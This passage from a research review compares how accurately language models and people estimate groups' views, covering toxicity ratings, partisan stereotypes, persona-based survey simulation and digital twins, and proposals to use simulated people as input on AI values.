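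The evidence that models project as people do is weak. A person who uses their own reaction to predict someone else's should give similar answers when reacting and when predicting, but the models' answers diverged sharply. There is stronger evidence that a model's default answers persist when its persona has little detail, since labels alone often left Democratic and Republican personas nearly indistinguishable. A direct test would resemble Krueger and Clement's experiment with students. Researchers would record a model's answers without a persona, have it estimate a group's answers to the same questions, and check whether its errors lean towards its original answers.

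## People and models given the same guessing task

Studies of people and studies of language models have mostly used different questions, so comparing their errors gives only a rough idea of whether people or models judge groups better. A few studies gave people and models the same task and scored their guesses against the same real answers. Models were more accurate than people in some of these and less accurate in others, depending on what they had to guess.

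### What a group finds toxic

Amin and colleagues used 120 online comments to test their argument that consistency can matter more than bias. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people gave their own view of how toxic each comment was. The researchers took the share of each group that called a comment toxic or very toxic as the correct answer. Other people and a range of language models then estimated that share without seeing any of the ratings.

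In the main comparison, a single estimate from any of three OpenAI models was more accurate than a single person's guess for all three groups. The models were also more accurate than people judging their own group. They were far more consistent than people, as expected, but also less biased. People guessed too low on average, while some models guessed slightly too high. People may have erred partly because they hedged toward the middle, at least when judging non-binary raters, who called the average comment toxic 63 percent of the time.

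Amin and colleagues compared models from several developers and found that some were more accurate than people and others were less accurate. Larger models were usually more accurate, but some mid-sized ones did better than larger ones from another developer.

One model estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. That is a fairly low standard. If 70 percent of women find a comment toxic, the average of three to five yes-or-no ratings will typically miss that figure by 20 to 26 points, compared with about 10 points for the average of 20 women's ratings.

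Averaging several people's guesses raised accuracy at first and then stopped helping, which Amin and colleagues attribute to errors the guessers share. The small number of guessers probably contributed too. For each comment, about eight people guessed for women or men, and three or four for non-binary people. The researchers simulated crowds of up to ten by drawing repeatedly from these guesses, so many crowds contained the same guess several times. A crowd of ten different people might have done better.

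The researchers also compared base models with the chat models made from them. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B had an average bias of less than 1 percentage point when estimating women's views, while the chat version's bias was almost 10 points. For Ministral 3 14B, the figures were about 2 and 9 points. The chat versions were still more accurate when each model gave only one estimate, because the base versions' answers varied widely between attempts. Later training therefore seems to make a model more consistent but also to add bias, perhaps because developers train chat models to be cautious about offensive text.

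### Where the parties stand

Jeoung and colleagues found that models did worse than people at placing the Democratic and Republican parties on ten issues from the US election survey. They had each model answer 20 times and compared its answers with the average position that each party's supporters gave for themselves. They measured exaggeration with g, the strength of a stereotype in Bordalo and colleagues' formula. A g of zero means no exaggeration.

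| Who placed the parties | Average g | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 1.03 |

On average, all six models exaggerated more than people did, but only GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did so clearly. The values varied so much across the ten issues that chance could explain the smaller differences. All six models are several generations old.

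The models exaggerated most where the stereotype theory predicts they would. On defense spending, the answer most distinctive of Republicans was 6 on the seven-point scale, but their most common answer was 4. GPT-3.5 placed the party 2.0 points too high on this issue and only 0.9 points too high on the general liberal-conservative scale, where the most distinctive answer was also the most common. The other three models in this comparison showed the same pattern. However, two issues are little evidence, and there is also more room to guess too high for a group that mostly answers 4 than for one that mostly answers 6.

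The human figures in this study average thousands of guesses, so individual errors mostly cancel out. The toxicity study compared a model with one person or a small crowd. The comparison therefore favors people in the first study and models in the second.

In an experiment on green consumption by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats as a group misjudged Republicans' views by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans misjudged Democrats' by 0.24. GPT-4o's errors were similar for both parties, at 0.61 for Republicans and 0.56 for Democrats. It did better than Democrats and worse than Republicans mainly because the two groups of people differed so much in accuracy.

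A single Republican's guess would probably have been less accurate than GPT-4o's. Republicans' average guess was only 0.19 points from the truth, but the published figures imply that their individual guesses had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points. One Republican's guess would typically miss by about 0.8 points, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4o. Many Republicans therefore started much further from the truth than their average suggests, which may help explain why they became more accurate after talking to a chatbot that was less accurate than that average.

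People also exaggerated the difference between the parties more than GPT-4o did in this experiment. The parties were 1.80 points apart in people's guesses about their opponents, 1.49 in GPT-4o's guesses, and 0.42 in reality. Jeoung and colleagues found the reverse, but their human figures included people's guesses about their own party, which are often more accurate.

### Telling groups apart

Most people find some comments toxic and others harmless, whatever their gender, so a guesser who ignores gender can still estimate each group's views fairly well. To test whether guessers knew how the groups differed, Amin and colleagues calculated the difference between two groups' ratings of each comment. If 70 percent of women and 60 percent of men found a comment toxic, for example, the difference was 10 points. The researchers then measured how strongly the guessed differences correlated with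 the real ones across comments. A guesser who always gave both groups the same figure would show no sensitivity to group differences.

The table shows this correlation for people guessing about their own group and for two of the 19 models tested.

| Who guessed | Women and men | Men and non-binary people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, about their own group | 0.265 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.313 | 0.071 |
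| GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort | 0.199 | 0.075 |

People and the best models did about equally well when the groups were women and men. For men and non-binary people, only GPT-5.1 with less reasoning came close to the human result. Nearly all the models fell short, although the evidence against any single one is modest, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.03 for the three that Amin and colleagues single out.

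The human advantage could come from projection alone, without anyone understanding how men and non-binary people differ. Men guessed about men, and non-binary people guessed about non-binary people. If each guesser started from their own reaction to a comment, the difference between the two sets of guesses would follow the real difference between the groups.

Projection can't explain how people guessed about the other gender. Men's guesses about women and women's guesses about men had a correlation of 0.353 with the real gender differences, the highest for this pair of groups. If people had simply given their own views, the correlation would have been negative, because the differences would have been reversed. They must have known something about which comments the other gender objects to more. Yet they judged the other gender's overall level of concern less accurately than their own gender's,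 especially when women judged men.

All of these correlations would be higher with less noisy data. With about 15 non-binary raters per comment, chance alone can shift their apparent difference from men by around 14 points on a comment that divides opinion. This noise may also be why neither people nor models could reliably predict the differences between women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues conclude that those two groups mostly agree.

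### Exaggerating a difference or inventing one

Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested people and models with four inkblots and eight abstract artworks. They chose these images because a model's training data may include many polls about political parties but is unlikely to include how Republicans interpret a particular inkblot. They showed some of the images to 300 people, who named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each image brought to mind. For each pair of groups, another 300 people predicted what members of both groups would name. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did both tasks, answering the first as a member of a group.

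To measure how different two groups seemed, the researchers had the same two models guess which group each set of words came from. If the groups' words are indistinguishable, about 50 percent of the guesses should be right. The table gives the two models' average accuracy.

| Groups compared | People's own words | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's predictions | Llama 3.2's predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
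| Republicans and Democrats | 48% | 61% | 87% | 75% |
| Men and women | 51% | 69% | 78% | 85% |
| Introverts and extroverts | 57% | 78% | over 99% | 96% |
| City and country people | 50% | 71% | 95% | 95% |
| Morning and night people | 51% | 75% | 88% | 83% |

These figures don't support a clear separation between people's errors and models' errors. In four of the five rows, people's own words revealed almost nothing about their group, but their predictions made the groups much easier to tell apart. Under the kernel-of-truth theory, a difference of zero stays at zero however strong the stereotype is. By this measure, people mostly invented differences too, though smaller ones than the models did. Only introverts and extroverts had a visible real difference to exaggerate. Zhao and colleagues draw a sharper distinction, concluding that people exaggerate real differences while models "hallucinate"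 stereotypes unrelated to how the groups really respond.

The method may also make the contrast between people and models look larger than it is. A language model that sorts words into groups probably relies on its own stereotypes, so it could easily recognize another model's stereotypes and miss real differences between people that don't fit them. The study also encouraged both people and models to produce differences. Before predicting, people read a false statement that research had found significant differences between the groups, and the models received the same prompts. Some of the invented differences may reflect compliance with the task.

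The content of the predictions is better evidence that models err differently from people. When the researchers mapped the words by meaning, people's predictions were fairly close to the associations people had given for themselves. GPT-4o mini's predictions formed separate clusters, far from both people's associations and its own earlier answers. A more direct test of exaggeration would check whether guessers assigned to Republicans the words that real Republicans used slightly more often.

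GPT-4o mini did much better when it played a group member. Its Republican and Democratic personas gave words that the sorting models could barely tell apart (52 percent), much like real people's. Gong and colleagues found the reverse, that asking about a group directly worked better than simulating its members. The results may differ because Gong and colleagues asked what share of one group would choose each answer, while the image study asked for the typical responses of two contrasting groups.

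Zhao and colleagues also report that the invented stereotypes persisted after they gave GPT-4o mini real participants' data. In that test, the model saw one person's associations with three images and predicted that person's associations with a fourth. Its predictions were too similar across people and hardly differed between groups. The test therefore shows that the model underestimated how much individuals vary, but not whether the data would have made its predictions about groups less stereotyped.

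Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, used made-up groups so that neither people nor models could have prior beliefs about them. In one task, 100 people and nine models read 39 statements about the behavior of two animal communities, then chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good and 8 bad acts, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, the same ratio. More than 40 percent of people chose the smaller community, but most models chose it significantly less than half the time. The results were similar when people and models chose between two companies to invest in.

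These choices are weak evidence that the models believed in a false difference. A cautious reader who starts with no idea of how well the animals behave would estimate 19/28, or 68 percent, good behavior in the larger community and 10/15, or 67 percent, in the smaller. The estimates differ because more evidence justifies more confidence in a high figure. Someone who always picks the community with the higher estimate would choose the larger one every time, even though its estimate is only slightly higher. The models may have chosen more consistently than people without seeing a larger difference. Asking them to estimate how often each community behaves well would test this.

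### When reasoning moves the estimate

Amin and colleagues found that having models write out their reasoning before answering often made their estimates of non-binary people's judgments less accurate. The reasoning of several models showed that they tended to stop estimating how many people would object and instead judged for themselves whether the comment met the definition of toxicity. The researchers call this criterion drift.

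One comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B estimated that 42 percent of non-binary people would find the comment toxic, on the grounds that the insult was aimed at men. Among the non-binary raters, 89 percent did. They presumably reacted to the comment's hostility, regardless of its target.

In the cases the researchers describe, reasoning lowered the models' estimates, which made them more or less accurate depending on whether they started too high or too low. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B estimated that non-binary people would call the average comment toxic 79 percent of the time, well above the true 63 percent, so reasoning brought its estimates closer to the truth. Qwen3 32B started at 61 percent and GPT-5.4 nano at 59 percent, so reasoning moved both further away.

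More reasoning may also make a model less sensitive to differences between groups. GPT-5.1's correlation with the real differences between women and men was 0.343 at medium reasoning effort and 0.199 at high effort. With only 120 comments, a drop this large could be due to chance.

Jeoung and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When asked to give reasons for where they placed the parties, all six models scored lower on the study's measure of stereotyping, with GPT-4 falling from 115 to 33. The measure takes the answer most distinctive of a party and divides how often the model gives it for that party by how often the model gives it for the other party. It then divides the result by the share of the party's real supporters who give that answer.

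This measure can fall even if the model's average placement hardly improves. Suppose a model answers 7 for Republicans all 20 times and never for Democrats. The researchers add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio is 21 to 1. If half of those answers change to 6, the ratio for 7 falls to 11 to 1, but the average moves by only half a point. Asking for reasons may have made the answers more varied without making them much more accurate. The two studies don't contradict each other, since only Amin and colleagues measured how much reasoning changed the estimates' distance from the truth.

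### Why averages are easier than differences

Models can be accurate about a whole population while exaggerating the divisions within it. In one test by Jeoung and colleagues, GPT-4 placed Democrats an average of 1.46 points too low on the issue scales and Republicans 0.46 points too high. In a population split evenly between the parties, these errors would partly cancel and leave the overall average only 0.50 points too low, but the gap between the parties would still be 1.92 points too large.

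Differences between groups are also hard to estimate for a model that doesn't stereotype. Suppose its errors about women and men are random and unrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 points each. The error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. If the real differences vary by only 5 points from comment to comment, the estimated differences will have a correlation of just 0.33 with the real ones. The best models and people achieved close to this for women and men. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't by itself prove that a guesser has a false picture of the groups.

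Powdthavee and Geiger had language models predict, for 125 countries, people's average estimate of the share of their compatriots who would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change. The predictions were scored against answers from the Global Climate Change Survey, an existing survey of almost 130,000 people, so an accurate prediction had to match people's misjudgment of their compatriots. When the prompt included the share of people in each country who were actually willing to give, along with other statistics, Claude 3.5 Haiku missed by an average of 4.6 percentage points on the countries used for testing, compared with 4.8 for a standard statistical model fitted to the other countries' survey results. Llama 4 Maverick missed by 7.0, GPT-4o mini by 13.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14.8.

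Giving the models the real figures didn't help all of them. The table shows each model's average error across all the countries when it was given only the country's name, and when it was also given the country's real willingness figure.

| Model | Name only | Name and real willingness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 |
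| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini relied too heavily on the figure for people's real willingness. They predicted that people would underestimate their compatriots by about 15 points, but the average underestimate was almost 29. A model can therefore have accurate information about what people think and still mispredict what they believe others think. The study doesn't show whether the models would have estimated real willingness more accurately than people did, because the researchers didn't ask them to estimate it.

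All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and for countries where fewer people use the internet, probably because their training text contains less about those countries. Amin and colleagues found a similar problem when they had 16 models estimate how many people in a group would find a chatbot's reply unsafe. Every model's errors grew as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women.

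A narrower group also has fewer raters, which makes the true answer less certain and could account for part of the larger error. But group size can't be the only factor, because several models became more accurate as the group narrowed from Generation Z to the men in it, and then to those men with no more than a high school education. Models may have learned more about some small groups than about the larger groups that contain them. No people made guesses in this test, so it doesn't show that they would have guessed more accurately for the narrow groups.

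Comparisons on the same task provide the least evidence about variation within groups. The toxicity study scored only averages. In the image study, the models' predictions were less varied than people's, but the human predictions came from hundreds of people, while each model's came from repeated runs of one system. Predictions from many people can look varied even if each person imagines a uniform group, as with the combined tokens in Dias and colleagues' study. Giving each model 20 tokens to place, as Dias and colleagues did with people, would allow a direct comparison.

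## Experiments that change what the model is told or asked

People predicted each other's opinions better after asking about them, but not after trying harder to imagine the other person's point of view. If the same is true of language models, a persona should become more accurate when its description includes information from the real person. Details a model made up shouldn't help, and neither should an instruction to think harder about the person.

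### Details made up by a model

Census data can tell a researcher how many 32-year-old Hispanic women live in Texas, but not what any of them believes. People who simulate a whole population therefore often have a language model fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the answers. They drew 1,000 people for each US state from census data and compared four kinds of persona:

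- census facts only (age, sex, race and state)
- a table that adds facts such as income and occupation
- a longer table that also adds political views, personality and hobbies
- a free-form life description

Llama 3.1 70B wrote the added details and then voted as each persona in the 2024 presidential election. Personas with only census facts came closest to the real result. The simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more. When the personas included life descriptions, the Democratic candidate won every state, but the Republican won the real election. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted left, although the model had probably seen those results in training. The pattern appeared across six models, including when one model wrote the personas and another voted as them.

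A small shift in votes can flip many states on a map of winners, but it would not turn the most Republican states Democratic. One likely cause is that the model assigned the personas' politics. If 40 percent of a state's voters are Democrats but the model makes 60 percent of the personas Democrats, the wrong candidate will probably win the simulated vote, even if the model predicts exactly how each party's supporters vote. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the simulation has the wrong mixture of members.

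The life descriptions were also unusually cheerful, often containing words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioning hardship. On questions outside politics, personas with more invented detail were more likely to choose an expensive eco-friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the results show only that the invented details changed the answers.

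*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes to personas made a model's internal representations of different personas more alike, so more detail doesn't necessarily make personas more distinct.

The long backstories that improved Kang and colleagues' partisan simulations are an exception. The researchers matched the finished stories to real participants, so the details the model invented couldn't change the proportion of Democrats.

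### Instructions to think harder

Telling a model to think harder usually made little difference. When Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o mini explain its estimates of how a group would answer, the estimates moved 0.003 closer to the real distribution, compared with an average error of 0.090. Reminding the model that the distribution didn't have to be symmetrical made the estimated averages slightly worse.

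Bang and colleagues told personas that real people often hold mixed views, and that they should answer as a specific individual rather than as a typical group member. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, this only reduced the correlation between answers about unrelated issues from 4.65 to 4.10 times the human level. It also made personas from the same party more alike, cutting the standard deviation of their answers from 41 to 33 percent of the human figure.

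The best evidence against the prediction comes from *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), a report by the polling company Verasight. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations doing badly. It reports that having GPT-5.4 reason step by step through each persona's characteristics reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 percentage points, the largest improvement of anything it tried.

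The final prompt included an instruction to think, but it also gave figures for how often people answer "Don't know", for example 18 to 35 percent of the time on policy questions they have seldom considered. This information about survey respondents may account for some of the improvement. In Amin and colleagues' study, reasoning without such information often worsened estimates of non-binary people's judgments.

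### Information from the person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of personas based on interviews. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The researchers gave a language model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict that person's survey answers. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. They have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a current model.

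| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details were barely better than giving everyone the most common answer, but the interviews and survey answers helped a lot. The combined version was about 92 percent as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but demographic details reached 76 percent by the same measure. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), an earlier version of the study showed a similar difference, with 83 percent for interviews and 74 percent for demographics.

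The information also made the simulations less stereotyped. With demographic details, the average correlation between personas' attitudes and their ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 for people. Interviews and survey answers reduced the personas' correlation to 0.38 and raised the standard deviation of their answers from 70 to 87 percent of the human figure.

Some of the gain came from answers that people had already given in their interviews, which Park and colleagues estimate cover about one survey question in ten. If the model would have got 60 percent of those questions right from demographic details alone, the stated answers could add at most about 4 percentage points to its accuracy. The interviews added 9 points, so the model must also have inferred answers that people never gave. For example, it could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

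When the researchers randomly removed 80 percent of each interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also reports that interviews generally improved predictions, but finds no evidence that richer, AI-led interviews helped more than fixed questions.

### Why real information sometimes fails

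Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that giving GPT-4.1 people's answers to more than 500 questions barely improved its accuracy. They compared these digital twins with the same people in 19 new studies. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so a one-point error on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers predicted which people would give higher answers than others.

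| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers did improve the correlation, and Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two similar people would answer 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while fuller twins answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers are off by one point per person, but only the fuller twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

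The results most likely differ because much of the information had little to do with the new questions. More than half of the 500 questions were about personality, and many others tested cognitive ability, while the new studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms and online privacy. Park and colleagues' interviews and survey answers were much closer in subject to what the model had to predict. Their newer model probably isn't the main reason, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results overall.

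Couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment likewise improved only on the statements they had asked about. Park and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Interviews and survey answers didn't help the model predict how people would divide or risk money in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic details, and 0.28 for always predicting the average choice. When Pohl and colleagues removed demographic and personality details from their personas, predictions of how people would change their minds didn't consistently improve or worsen. Those details were only weakly related to how real people changed their minds.

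Adding relevant information can make a simulated survey less accurate. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025), Verasight simulated 1,500 real respondents using a model that had already been given their party and ideology. It added voter records showing whether each person had voted in 2024, then the person's opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs. With all this information, GPT-5 gave the best estimate of how people would vote in the 2026 midterms, within one percentage point of the survey, but the worst estimate of Trump's approval rating. On immigration, the error was 11.3 points.

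The tariff opinion made individual answers match better, which can happen even when the total gets worse. Suppose 50 of 100 people approve of a president, and a simulation gets 20 approvers and 20 disapprovers wrong. It is right about 60 people, and its total is still 50. If new information reduces the errors to 15 in one group and 2 in the other, the simulation is right about 83 people, but its total is off by 13.

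Verasight's 2026 trial shows why information about a persona has to come from the person it represents. Its 1,000 personas had real census profiles, but statistical models assigned their party, ideology and past vote. The average error was 6.6 points overall, but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the simulation put both parties too close to an even split. Most other simulations exaggerate party differences. Verasight may have found the reverse because it used a separate model for each characteristic, which can produce too many unusual combinations, such as Democrats who voted for Trump. Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as expected when the personas share a bias.

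A model can also misuse information by treating it as a role to play. When Morris and colleagues added current news and national opinion figures to the prompts, all the personas moved toward the national figures, apparently because the model treated them as instructions.

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when models were given people's own posts. They had six models imitate 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 election on X (formerly Twitter). Each model replied to posts that the person had answered. It was given either the person's political leaning, or their username, profile text and 30 of their posts.

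The posts made the imitations more consistent. When DeepSeek's model imitated Republicans, the share of its replies that a classifier labeled pro-Republican rose from about 45 to 95 percent. But for politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent. The imitations also overused partisan symbols. DeepSeek's replies contained a rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as real replies did, and some campaign hashtags 10 to 15 times as often. The models caricatured users on both sides, but they caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

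As with single survey answers, this exaggeration could happen even if the models understood the users well, because a model that always writes a user's most typical post leaves out their less typical ones. The prompt encouraged this by telling the model to reply "according to your profile". The models didn't always exaggerate, though. When the prompt included posts, the larger Gemini model reproduced users' political leanings better than the other models did.

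*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) argues that how researchers organize the information may also matter, since summaries have worked well in some studies and badly in others. In Peng and colleagues' study, a summary did about as well as the full set of answers at about a tenth of the length.

### Asking about the whole group

Changing the question can help more than adding information. Gong and colleagues got closer to a group's real distribution of answers by asking for a direct estimate than by collecting 20 repeated answers from a persona. This was true for 77 percent of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. The personas did better mainly when nearly everyone in the real group agreed, because giving the same answer 20 times was then close to correct, while the direct estimate included too much disagreement.

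The errors in direct estimates were also more predictable. Using only the question and the group, the researchers could predict about half of the variation in the size of these errors, but they couldn't do this for the personas. A pollster could therefore use direct estimates where they are likely to be accurate and survey people on the other questions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to personas. Each one was a bare description repeated 20 times, so there was little to make the answers vary. Simulating 20 different people in detail might have worked better. Chen and colleagues also simulated individuals, but asked for probabilities. Among models that gave usable answers, this reduced the difference between real and simulated distributions on the World Values Survey from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04–0.05.

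Estimating the answers to each question separately doesn't show how a person's answers are related. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60 percent of a group want higher taxes and 50 percent want stricter gun laws. The share who want both could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. A campaign that needs to know that share would have to ask about the combination or simulate individuals.

The researcher also can't ask an individual follow-up questions or test how they react to a message. But current personas are a poor substitute for real reactions. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, personas given demographic details exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and personas given interviews and survey answers exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9.

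### Adding disagreement at random

Bang and colleagues tried to make personas disagree more realistically without using any individual's answers. They first compared personas from three models with human samples from three US surveys. The personas' answers about unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the human answers, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1 Sol, tested on one survey, was the most extreme on every measure, with personas that answered as if nearly everyone followed their party's positions.

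The usual remedies, such as making the model's choice of words more random or adding a backstory, weaken these correlations partly by making each persona less consistent. If personas answered at random half the time, the correlation between two questions would fall to about a quarter of its size, but the personas would contradict themselves if asked again. Real people switched sides on 8.1 percent of questions when a survey was repeated after ten days. Personas created with the usual remedies switched on 15 to 18 percent with Alibaba's Qwen model.

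Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting differences, which they call latent predispositions. Their method has four steps:

1. **Draw the predispositions at random.** Each persona gets a level of interest in politics, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue compared with others who share its politics. The prompt might state that its views on taxes are noticeably more conservative than theirs. The quarter of personas with the most interest in politics have no such differences. The 40 percent with the least interest differ on about four issues in five, because political scientists have found that less engaged people hold less consistent sets of opinions.
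2. **Get the model's probabilities** for each possible answer.
3. **Make the persona more consistent** by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. With the chosen setting, a 60 percent chance of answering yes becomes 94 percent.
4. **Adjust the answers** to match real survey totals, usually separately for each party.

The table compares this method with the best alternative that was about as consistent as people. The error is how far the correlations between questions are from the real ones. Some error is unavoidable because two human samples also differ somewhat, so the last column gives the share of the avoidable error that the method removed.

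| Model and survey | Two human samples | Best alternative | Latent predispositions | Avoidable error removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, five policy issues | 1.10 | 2.15 | 1.65 | 48% |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 0.72 | 1.36 | 1.11 | 39% |
| Qwen, federal spending | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Gemma, five policy issues | 1.10 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 43% |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 66% |
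| Gemma, federal spending | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 18% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the method reduced the error from 3.91 to 2.47 when the researchers matched only the overall totals. When they also matched each party's totals, the simple instruction to hold mixed views produced a smaller error than the method (1.91 compared with 2.22). The model applied each stated difference to every question on that issue, which made answers within an issue too similar. The researchers couldn't carry out the third step because the provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities.

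These results only appear to contradict the prediction that invented details don't help. The predispositions describe nobody real, but Bang and colleagues based the pattern of the random draw on what is known about real voters, and the adjustment to survey totals added more real information. The draw also pushes some personas left and others right, whereas a model that writes the personas' politics itself can push most of them the same way because of its own biases. The type of detail mattered too. When the researchers replaced the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines, Qwen's error on the five policy issues rose from 1.68 to 2.10. The method can make a simulated public more realistic, but it can't show what any particular person thinks.

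The prediction works better for individuals than for groups. Real information made personas more accurate when it was relevant to the question, and instructions to think harder mostly did little. But better information about individuals can make the group total worse. Several models given people's own posts also caricatured those people, whereas people in the experiment with couples didn't start to exaggerate their partners' opinions after asking about them.

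## What the errors do when simulated people supply values

A wrong answer from a persona does little harm until someone acts on it. Simulated value input means using persona answers as evidence of what people want or value when making a decision or writing an AI system's rules. The people concerned may then have to live with a policy or chatbot behavior based on a guess about their views.

### Proposals and practice

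Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made one of the more detailed proposals (*A proposal for importing society's values*, 2023). A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study an issue and decide on it, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is too much to repeat for the millions of questions about values that AI systems face. Leike would record real people deliberating on some of these questions and train a model to imitate each participant from a page or two about their background. Copies of the model would then deliberate on new questions. A ChatGPT user who objected to an answer could press a button to start a simulated assembly, and people could review the case if the assembly disagreed with ChatGPT. Leike wanted humans to keep making the important decisions, and warned that models carry stereotypes and are bad at simulating how people change their minds.

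Other proposals give the model more of a political role. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, explored a system built on models they had trained on Brazilians' preferences among 67 policy proposals. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes "proxy citizens" that policymakers could consult instead of running constant surveys. In the forum post *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, models representing groups such as Liberals and Environmentalists debate the rules for an AI system. The prompts state what each group cares about, so the debate starts from the prompt writer's stereotypes, and the model may add its own.

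Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one part of such a system in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025). They used data from 1,662 discussions in which small groups in the United Kingdom wrote opinions on a political question. A model combined the opinions into a draft statement, each person criticized the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers then trained other models to write the criticism in a person's place. They argue that a digital representative succeeds if the final statement is as good for that person as it would have been with their own criticism, even if the representative doesn't copy their words.

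By this standard the trained representatives did well, even when they replaced everyone in a group. But no participant judged the new statements, because another model predicted how much each person would agree with them. The representatives could also read each person's written opinion, which is much easier than inferring it. The standard also can't detect a process that ignores people. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the model writing the statements tends to disregard unusual criticisms. A representative that leaves out such a criticism may therefore score as well as one that includes it. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people away. The smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed and that the statement captured the nuances well, while the larger one raised the worry.

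Simulated people can also rate AI behavior or other content. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study simulators that label comparisons according to individual people's preferences. Developers can use these labels as training data. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes a simulated rater for scenarios about harms such as unemployment and political manipulation. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for severity and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations don't show whether its ratings were too high or too low overall.

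An older test with Llama 2 shows how such ratings can go wrong. According to *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), a persona described as a male Muslim migrant labeled text about Brexit much like two annotators with Western backgrounds and unlike the Muslim or migrant annotators. The test had only six annotators, so the match could be due to chance. Models trained on the personas' labels also did worse when tested against human labels.

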